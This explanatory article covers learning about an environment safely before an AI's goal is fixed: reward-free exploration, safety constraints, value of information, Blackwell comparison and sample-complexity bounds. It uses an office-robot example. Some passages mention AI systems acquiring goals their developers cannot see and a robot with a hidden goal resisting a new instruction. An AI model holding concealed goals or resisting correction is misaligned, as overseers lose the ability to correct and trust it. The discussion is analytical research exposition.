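# Learning about the world safely before an AI's goals are fixed

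## What it means to learn before the goal is known

An artificial intelligence (AI) system sometimes has to learn how its surroundings work before anyone has decided what it should do in them. Suppose the owner of an office building buys a mobile robot but won't decide for a week whether it will carry the post, patrol the corridors at night or check the boilers. Until then, the robot can drive around, push doors, call the lift and record what happens. If the week goes well, it can start on any of the three jobs at once. But while exploring, it could also break a vase, injure a cleaner or fall down a stairwell. Research on this problem belongs mostly to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, and to AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

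### Basic terms

The robot is an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Part of a policy might be "Push a closed door, and turn back if it does not move." Researchers usually describe the surroundings as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of states, actions and transition probabilities. A state here might record the robot's position, its battery charge, which doors are open and whether the vase is intact. A transition probability might be the nine-in-ten chance that a push opens the post-room door. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. If the door jams more often after a dozen pushes, the state must include the number of pushes.

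A *reward function* is a formula that defines the goal by scoring states and actions. For the post job, it might give a point for each letter delivered. Policies are then ranked by their expected total reward. Without a reward function, the states, actions and probabilities remain. The robot can still learn the building, in the sense of estimating its transition probabilities, but no policy yet counts as better than another.

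*Exploration* means acting in order to learn how the surroundings respond. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes it as taking actions that do not seem ideal given current information but help the agent learn. That description presupposes a goal, since without one no action is better than any other. Everything the robot does in its first week, before its goal is known, is exploration. In the paper's example, a person who wants to learn about tigers can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. The person needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. The robot needs similarly little to see that it should read the label on the fire alarm before trying the lever.

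An *irreversible action* is one after which the agent can no longer get back to some earlier state. For a robot on wheels, driving off the top stair is irreversible. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that most exploration algorithms with proven guarantees assume ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, or informally that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash. They instead count an exploring policy as safe if the agent, whenever someone recalls it, can get home with at least a chosen probability. To do so, the agent has to know which way leads home, not just that one exists. If a fire door locks behind the robot, and only one of two other routes, through the loading bay or through the plant room, leads back, the robot has to know which one.

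Finally, an *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. A full battery and an accurate floor plan would each help with all three of the owner's jobs. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, a set of hypotheses about the goals AI systems may end up with, lists knowledge, along with power and resources, as an intermediate goal that is useful in a wide range of settings. This grouping explains why information-gathering worries people. An agent that collects knowledge for no particular purpose may look very much like one that collects it in pursuit of a harmful goal.

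### Three ways for a goal to be missing

In the example, the designers or the owner will supply the goal later. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gave this situation its standard form, in which the agent first explores with no reward function, then receives one and must compute a good policy from the data it already has. The researchers wanted to avoid collecting new data every time engineers rewrite a reward function, which often happens many times before the behaviour comes out right. "No goal" here means no goal from outside. Something still has to select the agent's actions while it explores, so their algorithm uses temporary targets, awarding a point for reaching one particular state at one particular step.

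Alternatively, the owner knows what she wants and the robot has to work it out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Later papers call these assistance games. Most early examples had around ten candidate goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10^400. The robot in such a game has an objective from the start, which is to satisfy the person's reward function, but it doesn't yet know what that function is.

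A robot in this position can do harm by becoming sure too early. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At the point they examine, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second allows a block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person plays as if working alone and picks at random between equally good moves. Let p be the robot's initial probability that the first shape is the goal. The person, who wants the first shape, places a block at the side. That move was certain under the first shape and had probability one half under the second, so Bayes' rule raises the robot's estimate to p / (p + (1 − p)/2), or 2p/(1 + p). If p is 0.3, the estimate rises only to 0.46, which is still below one half, so the robot completes the wrong shape. The person has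 no move that would prevent this when p is below one third. Lazarski and Fisac solve the problem by having the robot assume that people choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would then have put the block on top, so a block at the side is clear evidence for the first.

Assistants built on language models face the same difficulty when requests are ambiguous. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks a question only when it expects the answer to improve the outcome enough to justify bothering the user. On a household planning benchmark, it reached preference satisfaction rates of 56 to 59 per cent, against 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards,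 it often found no benefit in asking first. Acting without asking is sensible for a question-answering system, but much less so for a robot holding the vase, because a broken vase can't be corrected afterwards.

The goal may also be missing because training has not yet settled what the system pursues. Suppose the manufacturer trains the robot in thousands of simulated buildings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviours such training will produce. The report describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because its training had fitted both goals equally well. Better data does not always help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system trained to judge whether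 code is correct, using labels that are always right. The system may learn to predict the correct label or the one a human engineer would give, and both policies are optimal in training.

The order of training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, 12 of them on a single object and 96 on two objects in succession. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly coherent, and a simple ranking of objects predicted the preferred one in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, and where the two training objects shared a feature, swapping the stages could change the final preferences significantly. If larger systems behave the same way, an early stage of training devoted purely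 to gathering information could instil a tendency to seek information that persists through later training. Brown and Young did not test this, and their small maze agents are very different from frontier models.

### Who does not know the goal

In the robot's first week, its later job has not been decided, so neither the robot nor anyone else can know what it will be. By contrast, a second-hand robot might arrive with its previous owner's instruction to inspect boilers still in force, without the new owner knowing. The two robots may behave identically for most of the week, driving around, pushing doors and building a map.

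Suppose the basement now has a door that lets a robot in but not back out until a technician comes. A job scores one if the robot can do it on Monday and zero if it cannot, and the three jobs are equally likely. For the new robot, going down early is worth one third, because it could then do only the boiler job. Staying upstairs is worth one, because it can still go down on Monday if it has to, so it stays. The second-hand robot has nothing to wait for and goes down on Friday. An owner who thinks its hidden goal is equally likely to be any of the three jobs should give a probability of one third to its going down then.

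Both calculations average over the same goals with the same weights, but they describe different things. The new robot does the averaging itself and so follows a single cautious policy. With the second-hand robot, the owner averages over the robots she might have bought, none of which hedges between goals.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) deliberately builds an average of this kind into the agent. While the agent carries out its present task, it earns extra reward for remaining able to do later ones, drawn at random from all the states someone might ask it to reach. Breaking a vase reduces this extra reward because a later task might be to put flowers in the vase. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an Alignment Forum post, addresses the observer's problem. It argues that near-identical behaviour in training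 can come from different motivations and lead to radically different outcomes once the system is in use.

Writers often confuse arguments about agents that do not yet have a goal with arguments about agents whose goal is unknown. The claim that most goals would lead an agent to seek knowledge concerns a population of agents that each already have a goal, so it does not establish that an agent still waiting for one will behave that way. Likewise, a proof that a waiting agent keeps its options open does not establish what a finished agent with an unknown goal will do. The remedies also differ. The owner can end the new robot's ignorance by announcing the job, but announcing a job to the second-hand robot may achieve nothing, or may give it a reason to resist, since obeying would interfere with the boilers. Training can produce either condition. A system may begin with no settled goal and finish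 with one that its developers cannot see, and they may be unable to tell when the change happened.

### Why the safety limit has to stand apart from the goal

A *safety constraint* is a limit on a cost that the agent must respect while it explores, whatever its goal turns out to be. The owner might assign a cost of one to every collision with a person and require the expected daily total to stay under a threshold. If she already had a reward function, she could instead subtract a penalty for collisions from the points for letters. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to such penalties even when the goal is known, because nobody can check beforehand which penalty will produce the level of safety they want, and a penalty that yields a careful robot at the end of training doesn't protect the people it meets during training. OpenAI's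 *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the accompanying software, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises until the car meets it.

The penalty method doesn't work before there is a goal, because there is no reward for delivering letters to weigh against the penalty for collisions. If penalties are all the robot has, its best policy is to sit in the charging dock all week and learn nothing. A constraint still works because it defines a set of permitted policies without using the reward function. Ray and colleagues observe that a rule against striking humans applies whatever the agent has to build. However, a limit on expected cost only limits an average, so a threshold of 0.01 collisions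 a day allows about one every hundred days.

Someone other than the agent has to state the constraint. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) explains why with the Heaven or Hell problem, in which one of two actions brings unlimited gain and the other unlimited loss, and an agent with no further information can only guess. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022), the agent explores without a reward function, but people give it the cost function, the threshold and a *baseline policy* that is known in advance to respect the constraint. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a cautious policy, obtained from earlier data or a simulator, and has the agent fall back on it when the predicted cost gets too high. This method tolerates poor performance during learning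 but requires safety in every episode. Other researchers let the agent ask a human mentor. Liaw and Plaut do without a mentor, but they assume that the agent can always decline to act and lose nothing by it.

Critics say this only moves the alignment problem from writing a correct reward function to writing a correct cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and they conjecture that a list of prohibitions will transfer between tasks better than a list of aims. The reply is reasonable, but the criticism is stronger before a goal exists. The constraint is then the robot's only information about what people want, so if the owner's costs cover people but not the vase, nothing stops the robot from breaking it.

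A ban on irreversible actions would remove the need to list harms. Ray and colleagues reject it as a general definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. Krakovna and colleagues add that a penalty for irreversibility punishes breaking an egg as much as setting the kitchen on fire. The first objection is weaker during a week of pure exploration, since no job yet requires an irreversible step. The ban also permits some harms. By Moldovan and Abbeel's test, a robot that bruises a cleaner and then drives home has done nothing unsafe, unless its model of the building includes the bruise.

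### Three questions for each case

These methods and arguments are hard to compare directly because they vary so much, but the same three questions apply to each: what does the agent learn, what keeps it safe while it learns, and what does the result assume, especially about what people knew and supplied beforehand?

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a "guide" agent in a simulator or laboratory that reports safety costs but no reward, with a bonus for reaching new states. The guide learns to explore widely within a cost limit, without learning any particular task. It can behave unsafely during this training because the environment is controlled. When the real task arrives, the guide collects the first data in the real setting, and a second agent, the "student", learns the task from there. The guide's policy protects the student,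 which imitates the guide until the student becomes reliable. This protection depends on the practice environment reproducing the dangers of the real one, such as the location of the stairwell in the office building, and on its cost limit being at least as strict.

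## Choosing an experiment when its use is unknown

A robot that explores before its job is fixed cannot observe everything in a week, so it has to choose what to look at. Leaving safety aside, this is the problem of choosing experiments, which statisticians have studied since the 1950s. The smallest version has only two unknown facts.

### Two bits and three tests

Suppose an agent does not know the values of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first might represent whether the post room is to the left or right of the lift, and the second whether the boiler room is. Goal X gives a reward of 1 for correctly guessing the first bit, and goal Y gives the same reward for the second. The two goals are equally likely, and the agent may run one test before it learns which goal it has and makes its guess. Test A reveals the first bit and test B reveals the second. Test C reports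 both bits, but each report is right 75 per cent of the time, with independent errors.

Without a test, the agent has to guess, and its expected payoff is 0.5 under either goal. The *value of information* of a test for a given goal is how much the agent's expected payoff under that goal rises if it sees the result before deciding. Test A raises the expected payoff under X from 0.5 to 1 and leaves it at 0.5 under Y. Test C raises it to 0.75 under both.

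| Test | Gain under X | Gain under Y | Average gain | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 bits |

The tests are equally useful on average, but only C guarantees a gain whichever goal the agent is given. If the agent tossed a coin to choose between A and B, it would expect to gain 0.25 under each goal before the toss. But whichever test the coin selected, the agent would gain nothing under one of the goals.

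The three tests tie only if the goals are equally likely. If X has probability p, test A is worth p/2, test B is worth (1 − p)/2 and test C is still worth 0.25, so even slight evidence that one goal is more likely makes A or B the best choice on average. C suits an agent or owner that cares about the worst case.

Even C's guarantee holds only for this list of goals. Suppose that under another goal, W, the agent gains 1 point for guessing the first bit correctly, loses 4 for guessing wrong, and scores 0 if it declines to guess. With C's 75 per cent accuracy, a guess has an expected score of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25, so the agent declines and C is worth nothing to it, while test A is worth 1. If the goal is instead to guess whether the two bits are equal, A is worthless, but C's reports give the right answer with probability 0.625. A claim that a test is useful whatever the goal therefore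 always depends on a set of goals that someone has to specify.

### Good's theorem

None of the gains in the table is negative, which follows from a result the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967: an agent never lowers its expected payoff by making a free observation before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the result back through Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who thought that some theories of probability could not explain why people prefer a probability based on all the available evidence. Someone betting on a horse, for example, would rather rely on a probability based on everything known about the race than on one based only on the jockey's name.

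To prove this, let f(j, k) be the probability of result k multiplied by the payoff the agent expects from act j after seeing that result. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, so it expects the sum over k of the largest f(j, k). An agent that does not look must pick one act for all results, so it expects the largest sum over k of f(j, k) that any single act j gives. The informed agent cannot do worse, because it could always choose the same act whatever it saw. It does strictly better unless some single act is best after every result. Under goal X, an agent that runs test A expects 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, against 0.5 for any fixed guess. Under goal Y, the agent's best guess of the second bit is the same whatever A reveals, so it expects the same payoff with or without the test.

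Since the inequality holds for each goal separately, it also holds for an agent that does not yet know its goal, whatever probabilities the agent gives to the candidate goals. But it only compares looking with not looking, so it cannot help an agent choose between A and C.

Good assumed an agent that maximises expected payoff and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. He also assumed that the observation requires no fees, delay or effort of thinking, and that it does not change anything the payoff depends on. Reading a floor plan usually meets this last condition, but pushing a door to see whether it opens may not. The theorem does not cover a destructive test D, which ruins something while measuring it, however little money, time or thought the test takes.

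*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, even when the observation is free and harmless, the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, which hold a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single number. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and a bet on heads wins 2 or loses 1, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Before betting, the agent can learn for free whether the claims "the coin shows heads" and "event E occurred" have the same truth value, but it has no idea how likely E is. After either answer, its probabilities for heads range from 0 to 1. If it judges bets by their worst expectation, it now declines the bet and gives up the expected payoff of 0.5. It would avoid this loss if it could commit beforehand to taking the bet. The exception therefore depends on how such an agent makes decisions in sequence, which the paper calls a potential source of controversy.

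### Measuring information in bits

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". He took it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which entropy measures uncertainty. The measure, *information gain*, is the expected fall in entropy. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1. A bit known with 75 per cent confidence has an entropy of −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.81. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Test A leaves 1 bit and test C leaves about 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 bits, so A gains 1 bit and C gains about 0.38.

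By this measure A is far better than C, although the two are equally useful on average for X and Y. This is because entropy falls faster as a guess approaches certainty. Raising the accuracy of a guess from 50 to 75 per cent takes 0.19 bits, and raising it from 75 to 100 per cent takes another 0.81, but each step adds the same 0.25 to the payoff. An agent that maximises information gain will therefore tend to pursue near-certainty about a few things when moderate confidence about many would serve its later goal just as well.

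Information gain is defined without reference to a goal, but it is not neutral between goals, because it equals the value of information for one particular task. In that task, the agent states a probability for every possible state of the world, and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, credits José Bernardo with this decision-theoretic justification in 1979, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) starts from the same formulation. In the two-bit world, the agent starts by giving each of the four states a probability of one quarter, which scores log₂ ¼ = −2. After test A, it gives the true state a probability of one half and scores −1, a gain of 1.

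An agent that maximises information gain thus behaves as if it already had a goal under which every difference between states matters in proportion to its uncertainty. If the robot's model of the office includes the pattern of every carpet tile, learning the carpets may give it more information than learning where the stairwell is. Restricting the unknowns to those that might matter can prevent this, but that requires some idea of the goal. There are also alternatives to Lindley's measure. In *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, Ginebra (2007) found no universal agreement on what counts as a valid measure, and set out minimal requirements that every measure should meet.

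### When one test beats another for every goal

An agent can compare tests without choosing a measure or a goal by asking whether one test is more useful for every decision problem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, contrasts this approach with fixing one decision problem. David Blackwell worked out when one test is more useful for all of them. Suppose a test reports both bits with 90 per cent accuracy. An agent can turn its result into that of test C, which is 75 per cent accurate, by flipping each reported bit with probability 3/16, since 0.9 × 13/16 + 0.1 × 3/16 = 0.75. The agent can therefore do anything with the more accurate test that it could do with C, whatever its goal. Statisticians call this deliberate addition of noise *garbling*.

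The converse is much harder to prove: if one test is at least as good as another for every goal, the agent can use the first to simulate the second. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this when there are only two hypotheses and left the general case open. Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein then proved the general case for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

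Two tests cannot be ranked in this way if one goal favours the first and another favours the second, and this is true of most pairs. In the two-bit world, none of the three pairs can be ranked. Processing A's result cannot produce a report on the second bit that is right 75 per cent of the time, and processing C's result cannot give certainty about the first bit. An agent that will receive its goal later would like to pick the test that is best for all goals, but usually no such test exists.

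Counting the bits each test carries does not settle which is more useful. If an agent can simulate one test from another, the simulated test never carries more information, so comparing bits can rule out a ranking but cannot establish one. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. An unknown takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. One act earns a reward of 1 if the value is 1, another earns 1 if it is 2, and no act earns anything if it is 0. With no observation, the best act has an expected reward of 3/8. One signal carries about 0.31 bits and raises this to 1/2. A second carries about 0.66 bits and leaves it at 3/8, because it mostly reveals whether the value is 0, when the agent's choice makes no difference. The second signal carries at least as much information as the first whatever probabilities the three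 values have.

Two tests that cannot be ranked on single runs may become comparable when both are repeated or combined with the same independent source of information. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) studies when this happens. If the agent already has a plan showing the second bit, A together with the plan reveals everything, and it beats C together with the plan for every goal. Which test the agent should run next therefore depends on what it already knows as well as on what it may be asked. Repetition does not make this pair comparable, because no number of runs of A reveals anything about the second bit or makes C fully reliable about the first.

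*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) applies the same idea to whole exploration policies. One policy explores at least as well as another if the history it collects can be transformed into the kind of history the other would have collected. The paper uses this standard to judge several common curiosity rewards in a toy environment with an alarm.

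### Spreading measurements over many unknowns

Optimal design, the branch of statistics concerned with how to allocate measurements, can be used to calculate how much precision an agent loses by not knowing its goal. Suppose there are d unknown quantities, and each measurement is of one quantity, with error variance σ². An average of m measurements has variance σ²/m. An agent that knows which quantity matters for its job spends all n measurements on it and ends with variance σ²/n. An agent that doesn't know makes n/d measurements of each quantity and ends with variance dσ²/n, which is d times as large. With 100 measurements and four quantities, its typical error is twice that of the informed agent. It would need 400 measurements to match the informed agent on every quantity.

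Measuring only one quantity is a worse idea here than in the two-bit world. The first few measurements of a quantity reduce its variance the most, so an agent that uses all 100 measurements on one quantity learns little from the last few and nothing about the other three quantities.

The factor of d assumes that each measurement concerns only one quantity, but an agent can sometimes avoid this factor by measuring several quantities together. For example, it can weigh two parcels on a two-pan balance by first putting both in the same pan to measure their sum, then putting one in each pan to measure their difference. Half the sum of the two readings estimates one weight, and half their difference estimates the other, each with variance σ²/2. Weighing one parcel twice would estimate its weight with the same variance but leave the other unweighed. Factorial designs, which vary several factors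 within one experiment, use the same principle. An agent without a goal has more reason than most to look for such measurements.

A real robot's data may also not reveal some quantities at all. *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that moves oddly on ice, where it may be hard to tell whether the ice or a worn actuator is the cause. The paper's method uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the data respond to a small change in each unknown. The inverse of this matrix limits how accurate any unbiased estimate can be (the Cramér–Rao bound). The method finds the combinations of unknowns that the data can determine, directs exploration towards them and reduces the influence of the rest. On navigation and manipulation tasks, the selection step improved performance by about 35 per cent and the reduction step by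 about 22 per cent.

Skipping quantities that are hard to measure is a sensible way to save effort, but the robot is then choosing experiments by what it can learn rather than by what a later goal will need. A hard-to-measure quantity may determine whether the robot falls on the ice, so an agent that skips it should at least record that the quantity is still unknown.

### What to remember until the task arrives

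While the agent waits for its goal after running its tests, it may not be able to store everything it saw. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth worked out what it has to keep. He started from a 1970 paper in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Wentworth objected that their proof shows only that a good regulator acts like one that first works out the state of the system and then responds to it. A thermostat could meet that standard without containing anything most people would call a model.

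In Wentworth's version, data arrive in two rounds. The agent stores a summary of the first round. The second round then "chooses which game" the agent is to play, and the agent acts using only the summary and the new data. He assumes that the agent plays optimally, that it stores only what it needs to do so, and that the possible games are varied enough. Varied enough means that whenever two sets of first-round data justify different beliefs about the system, optimal play differs in at least one game. Under these conditions, the summary must be equivalent to the agent's full *posterior*, the probabilities it assigns to every state of the system after seeing the data.

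A minimal summary distinguishes two sets of data only if they lead to different posteriors. It must do so then because the best play will differ in at least one game, whereas if the posteriors are the same, the best play is the same in every game.

Suppose the agent runs test C three times. Whether the reports on the first bit are 1, 1, 0 or 0, 1, 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 3/4, so the agent can forget their order. If all three reports are 1, the probability is 27/28. If only goals X and Y are possible, the agent can also forget whether the probability is 3/4 or 27/28, because it will guess 1 in both cases. If goal W is possible too, the agent has to remember how confident it is as well as its best guess, because under W it should guess at 27/28, where the expected payoff is 23/28, and decline at 3/4.

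Wentworth's result concerns what an agent keeps from data it already has. It gives no reason to gather more, and an agent with plenty of memory could store the raw reports and work out the posterior when the goal arrives. The summary may also take any form from which the posterior can be recovered, so the theorem does not guarantee a model that an engineer could read. It does explain why an owner who wants to be able to give her robot any job later is in effect asking for a robot with a general model of her building. If she can shorten the list of possible jobs, the robot can safely forget more.

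### Learning a model and finding an optimum

Builders of automated laboratories face the same choice with real experiments. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes two ways a machine can choose its next experiment. Bayesian optimisation looks for the conditions that maximise a measured quantity, such as the yield of a reaction, and explores uncertain regions only to avoid missing the best conditions. Active learning looks for the experiment that will most improve the model. An experiment near the predicted optimum may reveal little about the rest of the space, while one in an uncertain region may be informative even if it isn't expected to produce anything useful.

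King's example of active learning is BATCHIE, a system that designs screens of drug combinations. It chooses experiments to model how cells respond across the whole range of combinations, rather than to find the single best one. In a screen of 206 drugs on 16 cell lines, it made useful predictions after about four per cent of the possible experiments. A model of the whole range can help answer questions that nobody had asked when the screen began, such as which combinations affect one cell line but spare another. A search for the strongest combination would have been much less useful for this. People still have to choose the drugs, cells and measurements for such a system, so its later goals can vary only within those limits.

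Some designs combine the two aims. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a rule for self-driving laboratories that scores each experiment by its expected usefulness, plus a weight times its information gain, minus weighted terms for cost and risk. Keeping the terms separate shows what the laboratory is trading off, but someone has to choose the weights, and no choice is neutral. In the two-bit world, A and C have the same expected usefulness, so if their cost and risk are also equal, any positive weight on information gain selects A. If the agent is then given goal Y, it can't use anything it learned from A.

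## Exploring without a reward so that any later goal can be served

A robot learning a building makes thousands of choices, and what it sees early on can guide what it tries later. The simplest problem of this kind is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks one of several levers, each of which pays a random amount with a fixed average that the agent does not know. In the usual version, the agent keeps its winnings, so each pull of a poor lever lowers its expected winnings. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, studied a version in which the agent keeps nothing and is judged only on which lever it believes is best after n pulls.

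### Naming the best lever

Researchers score the usual version by *cumulative regret*, which is the best lever's average minus the average of the lever the agent pulled, added up over all pulls. *Simple regret* is the same difference for only the lever the agent names at the end. Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a trial of treatments for a severe disease and a test of face creams. Every patient who gets the wrong treatment matters, so the trial should keep cumulative regret low. The cosmetics company cares only about the cream it eventually sells, so its test should keep simple regret low.

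To keep cumulative regret low, an agent has to mostly stop pulling levers that look bad. Good algorithms pull each inferior lever only about log n times out of n. One of them, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), scores each lever by its average reward so far plus an allowance that shrinks as the agent pulls that lever more, then pulls the lever with the highest score. To reduce simple regret as fast as possible in the long run, the agent should instead give every lever a fixed share of the pulls.

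Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the cumulative regret an algorithm guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be in the worst case. This is because the best lever may pay nothing on its first pulls. The probability of such an unlucky run falls exponentially with the number of pulls, so an agent that gives up on losing levers after only a few pulls has a fairly high chance of abandoning the best one and never discovering its mistake.

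Suppose two levers pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average. If the agent alternates between them for n pulls and then names the one with the higher average so far, its expected simple regret is at most 0.1 × e^(−0.01 × n/2). This bound is 0.00067 after 1,000 pulls and 0.0000045 after 2,000. For UCB at a typical setting, doubling a large number of pulls only divides the corresponding bound by about four. But alternating for 2,000 pulls also gives up 100 points of expected winnings, which matters if the agent keeps what it wins.

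This result applies to long runs. With a moderate number of pulls, UCB can identify the better lever more reliably, because it concentrates on the most promising levers. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, describes a compromise called Successive Rejects, which drops the worst-looking lever after each of several phases.

The agent in this problem still has a goal, since it sees the payouts and is trying to find the highest, but it no longer loses anything by exploring. An agent exploring before its goal is known sees no payouts, and it usually can't pull whichever lever it likes right away, because it first has to get to the room the lever is in.

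### Practising how to get everywhere

In the reward-free setting of Jin and colleagues, the agent explores an MDP with S states and A actions in *episodes* of H steps, each starting afresh. It later receives a reward function that assigns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and it must use its stored data to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. With high probability, this must hold for all reward functions at once, including any that an adversary designs. The *sample complexity* is the number of episodes the agent needs.

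Exploring at random would take far too long. If the plant room lies at the end of a corridor where the robot must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, a robot acting at random gets there about once in a million attempts. The algorithm therefore has the robot practise getting to each place.

For the state "in the plant room" and the seventh step of an episode, for example, the algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in the plant room at step seven and 0 for everything else. A policy's expected reward is then the probability that the robot is in the plant room at step seven, so the best policy is the one most likely to get it there. The agent runs EULER, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, on this reward for a set number of episodes and keeps every policy it used. It then changes each of these policies only for the plant room at step seven, where the robot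 now picks each action with equal probability. The agent does the same for every other combination of state and step, and puts all the policies into one pool.

The agent then starts collecting the data for its model. For each new episode, it draws a policy at random from the pool, follows it and stores the result. Once it is given a reward function, the agent estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If it pushed the plant-room door 40 times at a given step and the door opened 36 times, it estimates a 0.9 probability of the door opening at that step. It then finds a policy using a standard planning method such as value iteration, which works backwards from the last step.

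The agent will never learn much about states it can hardly ever reach, but Jin and colleagues show that it can ignore them. They call a state at a given step *significant* if some policy reaches it with probability at least δ, and they set δ to ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and a mistake in any of them loses at most H points. Since the agent reaches each insignificant one with probability below δ, together they reduce its expected score by at most SH × H × ε/(2SH²), which is ε/2.

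For the significant states, the pool gives the agent enough data. About one in SH of the pool's policies aims at any given state and step, and on arrival it picks each action with probability 1/A. Allowing a factor of two for imperfect practice, no policy can take a given action there more than 2SAH times as often as the pool does. With enough episodes, the model then predicts the value of every policy under every reward function to within ε. When the agent picks the policy that looks best in its model, it may have underrated the truly best policy by ε and overrated its own choice by ε. The planner may add another error of ε, for a total of 3ε, so the agent aims for a third of the error it can accept.

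### What it costs to serve every goal

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε episodes. Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε². An agent that knows its reward function from the start needs only about H²SA/ε², so preparing for any later goal multiplies the number of episodes needed by the number of states.

An example with a faulty lift shows where this factor comes from. Suppose the lift takes the robot to one of 100 floors, each with probability 0.01, and the robot has ridden it 10,000 times. If the owner chose 50 of the floors beforehand and pays 1 for arriving at any of them, the robot's estimate of the lift's value is off by about 0.004 on average, because overestimates for some floors cancel underestimates for others. But suppose the owner instead pays 1 only for the floors where the robot has arrived less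 often than expected. The estimated frequency of each floor is off by about 0.0008, and the errors on the roughly 50 rewarded floors all have the same sign, so they add up to about 0.04, ten times the earlier error. To reduce this error tenfold, the robot would need 100 times as many rides, a factor equal to the number of floors.

An agent with one fixed goal needs a single average for each state and action, but an agent that must be ready for any goal needs the whole distribution over next states. The proof of the lower bound uses an MDP with many such lifts, each with its own slightly uneven distribution over the same floors. A later reward function can reward taking any one of the lifts and reaching any set of floors, so the agent has to learn every lift's distribution.

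The extra factor of S therefore comes from covering *every* goal, and an agent that only doesn't know which goal will come needs far fewer episodes. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) showed this for an agent that will later have to perform N tasks. Its algorithm treats all rewards as zero and adds a bonus for each action that shrinks with the number of times the agent has tried it in that state. The agent goes wherever it expects to collect the largest bonuses. It needs at most about log(N) × H⁵SA/ε² episodes, which grows with S rather than S². While exploring, it has to know how many tasks there will be, but not what they are. Going from three possible tasks to a thousand multiplies this bound by about six.

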